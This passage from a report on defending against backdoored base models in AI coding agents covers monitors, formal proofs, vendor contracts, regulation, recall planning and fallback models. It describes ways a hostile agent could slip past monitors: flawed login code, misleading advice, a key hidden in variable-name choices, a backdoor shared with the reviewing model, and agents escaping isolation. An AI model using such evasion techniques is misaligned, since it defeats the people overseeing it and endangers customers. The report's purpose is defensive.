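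Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker for such changes. Of the 51 revisions they prepared, 21 kept every legitimate task working. The checker approved all 21 and none of the other 30. But a revision that keeps old tasks working can still be unsafe. For example, raising the number of emails an agent may send preserves all its old tasks but also lets it send a second email.

In one trial of Agenra, attacks made an unprotected Qwen agent send a private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to zero, as did a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand. But blocking the harmful action did not help the agent do its real task, which it finished in only five of 20 runs with or without protection.

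### Applying the rules to the coding agent

The example firm could combine these methods by running the agent in a virtual machine, tracking secret files and giving it access to one project at a time. Its rules might look like this.

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a password file, or any file made from it | Block | No coding task needs it |
| Change system files or the monitor's own settings | Block | The agent could weaken its own limits |
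| Delete the project's history | Block | The firm would lose its record of what changed |
| Add a software package or contact a new address | Hold for approval | Often legitimate, but also a way to bring in hostile code or send data out |
| Add a script or a coding tool's settings file | Hold for approval | Either may run commands later, as the Miasma worm's files did |
| Publish code or send it to customers | Hold for approval | Hard to reverse |
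| Edit ordinary project code and run its tests | Allow | This is the agent's job |

An approval should cover one exact action. Under Shivakumar and colleagues' optional approval system, a person's approval of an email no longer applies if the agent then changes the email. People who receive too many requests would learn to approve them without reading. In the Trident experiments, users received roughly one request per attacked run on the test built around untrusted content, and only 5.7 to 8.8 per cent of those requests showed the attacker's action. Attacks are much rarer in normal work, so nearly all the requests the firm's staff saw would be harmless.

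The last row of the table shows where a backdoored model could do the most damage unnoticed. The agent might write a login check that accepts an expired password in one unusual case. The agent is allowed to edit that file and contacts nobody, and the project's tests pass because none of them covers that case. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot stop malicious edits to permitted code. If the firm ships the code, the flaw ends up on its customers' machines, which the monitor does not cover.

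Bad advice gets past the monitor for the same reason. The agent could recommend a weak encryption method or report that a dangerous change is safe. A person who follows the advice performs the harmful action with their own permissions, so the monitor has nothing to block. Hempel and colleagues leave harm caused by the agent's text alone out of scope, and *Trident* also excludes misleading summaries.

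A hostile model could also hide secrets in permitted work. For example, it could encode a 256-bit encryption key as 256 choices between two equally good variable names. If the firm later published the code, anyone who knew the scheme could recover the key. Hempel and colleagues exclude such hidden channels. The surest defence is to prevent the agent from reading the key, because no rule about uploads can distinguish this code from any other.

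For these harms, the firm has to examine the agent's work as it would an untrusted programmer's. It can test security-critical code separately, have specialists write those tests, and keep the agent away from code that checks passwords or handles payments. Reviewers will still miss some flaws, as did the practitioners in Briglia and colleagues' study who preferred tampered model code.

### Using a language model as the monitor

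Another language model can try to judge whether a change to a login check makes sense, which a fixed rule cannot do. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's coding tool that uses a model to review each command. Running on Claude Sonnet 5 with its default rules, Auto Mode caught 315 of the 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of honest runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy in writing, false alarms fell to 3.5 per cent and the number of attacks caught fell to 307. Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, because it reviewed only the command that started each script.

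The comparison covered only attacks that Tether could in principle detect. An imperfect reviewer may be better than none for catching the flawed code and bad advice that Tether cannot evaluate. A firm can use both fixed rules to control actions and a model to review content, as long as the model cannot overrule the rules.

The reviewing model needs a different base model from the agent's, because otherwise the two could share a backdoor. Hempel and colleagues tested agents and reviewers from one model family. When both were the same model, attacks succeeded in at most 1.4 per cent of cases on AgentDojo's banking tasks. This result is encouraging for defending against injected instructions, but it provides little evidence about shared backdoors because the models had none planted.

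A backdoor shared by the agent and the reviewer could easily defeat the reviewer. The reviewer in Kairos reads the untrusted text behind a held action to judge it, so a comment in a code file that triggers the agent's backdoor may also trigger the reviewer's. This would break Hempel and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer may make mistakes but is not malicious.

The damage from a compromised reviewer would depend on how much the fixed rules forbid. A reviewer in Kairos can release only actions that the monitor has held, and can never override a refusal. But the experiments used no rules that refused an action outright, so that the results would not depend on the researchers' knowledge of the attacks. With that setup, a compromised reviewer could have released every action the monitor held. The example firm should therefore put its most important prohibitions in fixed rules.

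### Proving that the small core is correct

A monitor can have bugs too, but it is much easier to verify than a model's weights. Its rules have exact meanings, so engineers can prove statements about every possible sequence of actions. Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's 24-rule policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the policy, including that secret data never leaves the local network, however many steps the agent takes.

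Engineers do not have to trust whoever writes such a proof. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write theirs, and Lean's small checking program would have rejected any invalid step. People still need to read the statement being proved, since a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless.

The proofs are also limited to the policy engine. They don't cover the part of Tether that translates operating system calls into actions such as "copy" and "upload". The researchers tested this translation by telling an agent to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time against an early version, which missed some ways of giving a file a second name. It never succeeded after the researchers fixed those gaps, although a more capable attacker might find other gaps.

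Agenra has a similar boundary. Its authorisation core runs functions that the researchers proved correct in Lean, but they still have to trust the Python code that translates policies and passes each call to the core. A correct core can also enforce an incomplete policy. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their agent trials, the original policy allowed five emails whose text came from the wrong source. The core had worked as designed, but the policy had no rule about the source of the text. After the researchers added one, all five emails were blocked.

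Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The seL4 proof covers its software's behaviour much more fully than the library proofs do, some of which only rule out certain crashes for inputs up to a set size. Still, easier proofs could extend verification to the unverified proxies, file systems and translation code that monitors now depend on.

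### When isolation fails

All these designs depend on the agent staying inside its boundary. Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the virtual machine, Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the operating system's kernel, and Zhang does not claim to provide isolation that strong. These assumptions are harder to accept now that models are better at hacking.

METR's August 2026 investigation of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. Neither case tested the monitors described here, but given both, it is unsafe to assume that a capable, hostile model could not evade a monitor.

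The firm can limit what the agent would find if it escaped. It can run the agent on a separate machine with no customer data and no route to the firm's main network, and store the monitor's logs elsewhere. It can also keep passwords out of the agent's environment. FORGE can add a password to an approved request after the request leaves the agent, so the agent can use the service without holding the password.

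## Dividing responsibility and responding to a fault in the base model

If a backdoor gets past the monitor, someone has to stop the agent, trace the fault and replace the model. The people who can do these things usually work for different companies. The software firm in the example can switch off its agent within minutes, but only the base model's developer has the training data, and only the host can see which files its machines have loaded.

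### Dividing up the controls

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) proposed a division of duties in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* in May 2026. The framework splits a system into five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component, so that nobody can assume someone else is dealing with it.

| Party | Main controls | Evidence a buyer can request |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Check data quality, record where data came from, protect personal information | Dataset descriptions, lineage and consent records |
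| Model maker | Train securely, test the model, record versions, disclose weaknesses | Model cards, training data documents, results of attack tests |
| Host | Protect the endpoint, check files as they load, run models in isolation | Security audit reports, penetration test summaries, deadlines for incident reports |
| Application builder | Filter inputs and outputs, limit access to tools and data, let a person stop the agent | Design documents, safety tests, tests of the stop control |
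| Organisation using the product | Set acceptable risks, classify data, train staff, plan for incidents | Policies, a risk register, audit reports |

In one of CoSAI's examples, an attacker's instructions make a chatbot reveal customers' personal data. The model maker is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting it. The host is responsible for isolating customers from one another, and the application builder for giving the chatbot access to the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and for having an incident plan. This division is useful because it gives each party something specific to fix.

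CoSAI does not strictly follow its own rule. It says the agent platform and the application builder should share accountability for the most autonomous agents, even though confusion could do the most harm in these systems.

The division also fits open-weight models awkwardly. CoSAI treats a customer that brings its own model to rented machines as fully accountable for the model's behaviour and for governing its training data. The example firm is close to this position, yet it has never seen the training data. The volunteer who compressed the model counts as a model maker but has no contract with the firm or obligation to it. The firm could avoid relying on the volunteer by compressing the developer's original weights itself.

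An accountable company therefore has to answer for a fault whether or not it could have found it. Customers tend to hold the company they dealt with responsible. CoSAI cites Air Canada, which had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) similarly makes application providers accountable for controls in the products they offer. Neither scheme requires a supplier to compensate anyone, and CoSAI leaves remedies to contracts and the law.

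### Contract terms that produce evidence

A buyer needs notice of changes because its test results apply only to the version it tested. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that hosts may change their serving systems without notice and alter a model's behaviour in ways customers cannot detect. A notice clause that covers only the model's name would miss most such changes, so the example firm's contract should also cover the weights, number format, adapter, chat template, system prompt and type of processor.

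Disclosure should cover safeguards too. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced language models, and users could not see when they applied. *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the paragraph, which lists prompt changes, steering vectors and light fine-tuning as possible methods.

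According to Ready, a developer who trains small models for a travel product, Anthropic put the share of developers affected at 0.03 per cent. Ready objected that someone who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or a hidden limit had applied. Anthropic had disclosed the policy but not each occasion when it applied, so a buyer who wants that information needs a contract term requiring the supplier to mark every affected response.

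Audit access helps little if the evidence concerns the wrong property. CoSAI suggests asking hosts for proof that their systems match the declared configuration, scans of their software, access logs, signed records of the model's origin, and outside security assessments. These all help show that the host is competent and honest. Only the records of the model's origin are relevant to a backdoor in the base model, and they cannot rule one out. To check for a backdoor, the buyer should ask for the right to scan the weights or have an independent auditor scan them under a confidentiality agreement.

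Incident reports need a deadline and enough detail to act on. A useful report identifies the affected versions by hash, describes the trigger if known, and lists any other models the supplier trained on the faulty model's outputs. Deadlines add up along the supply chain. If the developer, the host and a reseller each have 72 hours to warn the next company, the product's maker may not hear for nine days. The example firm should ask for warnings directly from every supplier it can contract with, and watch for public warnings about the open-weight base, whose developer may not know the firm exists.

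The contract should also require the host to keep the previous version available for a fixed period, since the firm cannot roll back to a model that the host has deleted.

### What European law adds

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on the *provider* of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants would take on the provider's duties.

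The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. A coding agent is not normally high-risk, however, so the example firm would have to negotiate for the same information.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A firm that plans to rely on Article 25 should confirm which date covers its product.

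Since August 2025, the Act has separately required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data and to give companies that build on their models documents explaining the models' abilities and limits. Makers of open-source models are exempt from providing these documents unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. The example firm might therefore receive only the public summary.

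A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The modifier's duties then cover only what it changed. Cursor's Composer 2 shows how the threshold works. If only about a quarter of the computing behind it came from its base, as Cursor has said, Cursor added three times the base's computing:

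0.75 / 0.25 = 3

That is nine times the threshold, so Cursor would probably be a provider if it offered the model in the EU. The consultancy's adapter and the volunteer's copy would fall far below the threshold, even if the volunteer added some fine-tuning. The threshold identifies companies that have done enough training to document. It is a poor guide to who could have made the model dangerous, because an attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, which takes very little computing.

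### Promises in the United States

American commitments are mostly voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report from early December. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

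A downstream developer could learn from an audit that someone independent had examined how a supplier controls access to its weights or responds to incidents. The developer would learn much less about a particular model unless the auditor tested that model and published the results. METR, for example, ran no new tests of the models when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The accord also leaves out many suppliers of open-weight models, including Moonshot, which made Composer 2's base model.

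In June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models for up to a month before release. The examination concerns national security risks, so a customer would learn little from it about whether a model writes safe code.

### Why disclosure rules often disappoint

California law AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this law and the EU's data summary both fall short of their aims.

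The information that disclosure rules require often does not serve their stated purpose. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of training data from several kinds of access to it. With *membership access*, an outsider can submit a document and learn whether the training set contained it. With subset or full access, the outsider can examine some or all of the data. Most current rules require only descriptions. A statement that a model was trained on public code would not help a firm find poisoned files in that code, but membership access would let the firm check whether the training set contained a file already identified as poisoned.

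Enforcement is also weak, because regulators can rarely verify a developer's description of its training data from the finished model. A model may be unable to reproduce a document it was trained on, and the same text may appear in several sources. Checking that a developer used the data it disclosed is easier than checking that it disclosed everything. For backdoors, checking for undisclosed data matters more, because the disclosure is unlikely to include an attacker's data.

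Publishing information may still not change anyone's behaviour. Shen and colleagues draw on research into nutrition labels and other mandatory disclosures, which people often find neither clear nor useful.

These summaries still have some value to a downstream developer. According to Shen and colleagues, AB 2013 covers whether and how a developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a model or other program generated. That could be the first hint that a product's model was trained on another model's output, although a high-level summary might not name that other model.

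### Responding when the base is faulty

Suppose researchers announce that the example firm's base model uploads passwords when it reads a certain comment in a code file. The security vendor Zentera lists this kind of announcement as one of six events that should start a recall. The others are a file whose hash does not match the approved hash, a withdrawn licence, compromised loading code, strange behaviour that staff trace to the model, and an internal investigation that implicates it.

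The firm should decide in advance who can take the model offline. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) assigns that decision to an incident commander and the technical work to engineers, with lawyers advising. The response then has five parts, but the firm should start restricting the agent before it finishes looking for other affected products.

To identify affected products, the firm searches its inventory for the hash of the faulty version and for compressed copies, adapters and fine-tuned models derived from that version. It also asks suppliers of closed products whether they used the same base model.

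Engineers restrict the agent's permissions by cutting its network access, disabling its tools and replacing any passwords it could have read. They can let the agent keep suggesting code changes for people to review if the firm accepts the risk that some will be flawed. CoSAI advises copying the evidence first, including the weights, logs and any database the model searches, because containment can destroy it.

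The firm can replace the base model or roll it back, but an earlier version helps only if it predates the fault. Older versions of the consultancy's adapter would not help, since they all depend on the same base. Further fine-tuning is no substitute, because backdoors often survive it. The firm also has to clear any notes the agent saved for later sessions, or the old model's text could influence the new one.

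**Past outputs need to be re-examined**, because replacing the model does not fix the code it has already written. Investigators need logs that show who made each request, when, which model version responded, what it wrote and which tools it called. CoSAI recommends keeping the raw outputs, because the same request may produce a different answer next time. The firm should keep its own copies, because a backdoor could easily go unnoticed for longer than the 30-day retention period for customer data that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.

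The firm retests the replacement by trying to reproduce the attack inside the finished product. Because passing this test rules out only the known fault, the firm then repeats its full set of safety tests. CoSAI recommends restoring the service in stages under closer monitoring.

Good records make the fourth part much faster. Suppose the agent has made 20,000 code changes, 3,000 of them with the faulty version, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check each change. If the logs record the version, the firm can review just those 3,000, which takes 750 hours. If they don't, it has to review all 20,000, which takes 5,000 hours. Searching the logs for the fault's trigger would narrow the work further, but only if someone knows what the trigger is.

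Missing lineage records and distilled models cause delays throughout.

| Part of the response | If lineage records are missing | If a product uses a model distilled from the faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Engineers have to compare weights or question suppliers, one product at a time | Comparing weights will not reveal the link, so the firm depends on training records |
| Restrict | The firm has to restrict every product that might be affected | The student may keep its full permissions because nobody has connected it with the fault |
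| Replace | Nobody knows which earlier versions are safe | Withdrawing the teacher leaves the student unchanged; the student needs replacing or retraining too |
| Re-examine | Reviewers cannot narrow the search by base model | Reviewers have to check the student's outputs as well as the teacher's |
| Retest | Testers do not know which published triggers to try | The student may have inherited a weaker or different form of the fault, so trying the original trigger is not enough |

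To find gaps in its records before an emergency, a firm can pick one of its models at random, pretend it is faulty and time how long staff take to list the products that use it. CoSAI recommends running exercises based on attack scenarios every three months.

How quickly a supplier can help depends on who holds the weights. The owner of a closed model can switch it off for everyone at once. Someone who has published open weights can remove the download page and issue a warning, but has no control over copies people have already made.

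### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A closed model can suddenly become unavailable, as Anthropic's customers saw on Friday 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer.

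AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the withdrawal at 10:36 that evening, just over five hours after the directive. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, but it described the withdrawal as the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic understood that the government had acted because it learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking, not because of a backdoor. The company said the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of its kind.

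Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers had an obvious substitute. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the AP and Xinhua reports describe what customers did. A product that could switch to Opus 4.8 might have been less capable for a while, but one that could call only Fable 5 would have stopped working.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Customers who used the models through the large cloud platforms regained access slightly later.

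When the service returned, Anthropic had added safeguards, and some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Anthropic said that some routine coding requests would go to an Opus model instead. Customers therefore had to repeat their tests and list two models in their inventories rather than one.

A notice clause could not have given these customers more than a few hours' warning, since Anthropic had none itself. Commercial disputes usually leave more time. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reported on 30 August that OpenAI planned to stop supplying models directly to Cursor on 12 November, after SpaceX bought the coding tool. That gave Cursor's customers at least 74 days to prepare. They could connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, but several features depended on access that Cursor arranged. Popular AI advised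 keeping prompts, project rules and tests in a form that works with other models and platforms.

### Keeping a second base model ready

A firm can shorten an interruption by having a second base model ready. To prepare it, engineers have to adjust the prompts and tool descriptions, train a new adapter and run every safety test on the second model. They then have to repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

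Whether this is worth the money depends on how often the firm expects to lose its main model. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent a year, each day without the agent costs $20,000, and an interruption lasts 19 days, as it did from 12 June to 1 July. If a prepared substitute cuts that to two days, the expected saving is

0.10 × 17 × $20,000 = $34,000 a year

At $25,000 a year, the substitute pays for itself. But if half of the events that disable the main model also disable the substitute, the saving falls to $17,000, which is less than the substitute costs. These figures are illustrative, and a hospital or bank might value continuity far above its daily cost.

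The two models can fail together for many reasons. They may have the same base under different names, as Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 did, or one may have learned from the other's outputs. Two developers may have independently collected the same poisoned web pages. One export directive could cover several American suppliers. The software that switches between models can also be a shared weakness, as the attack on LiteLLM showed.

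The best substitute therefore depends on which loss the firm is preparing for. An older model from the same supplier is easy to prepare and would have been enough in June, but it will not help if the supplier ends the contract. A model from another company will help in that case. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines can keep running in either case, but the firm must then host, secure and test it.

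A second model can also increase risk. If both models handle live requests, a backdoor in either can cause harm. A substitute that has no passwords and receives no real work adds little danger until the firm switches to it. The firm should have a person approve the switch. If the switch were automatic, an attacker who could disrupt the main model could choose when the substitute takes over, and could then carry out an attack even if only the substitute had a backdoor.
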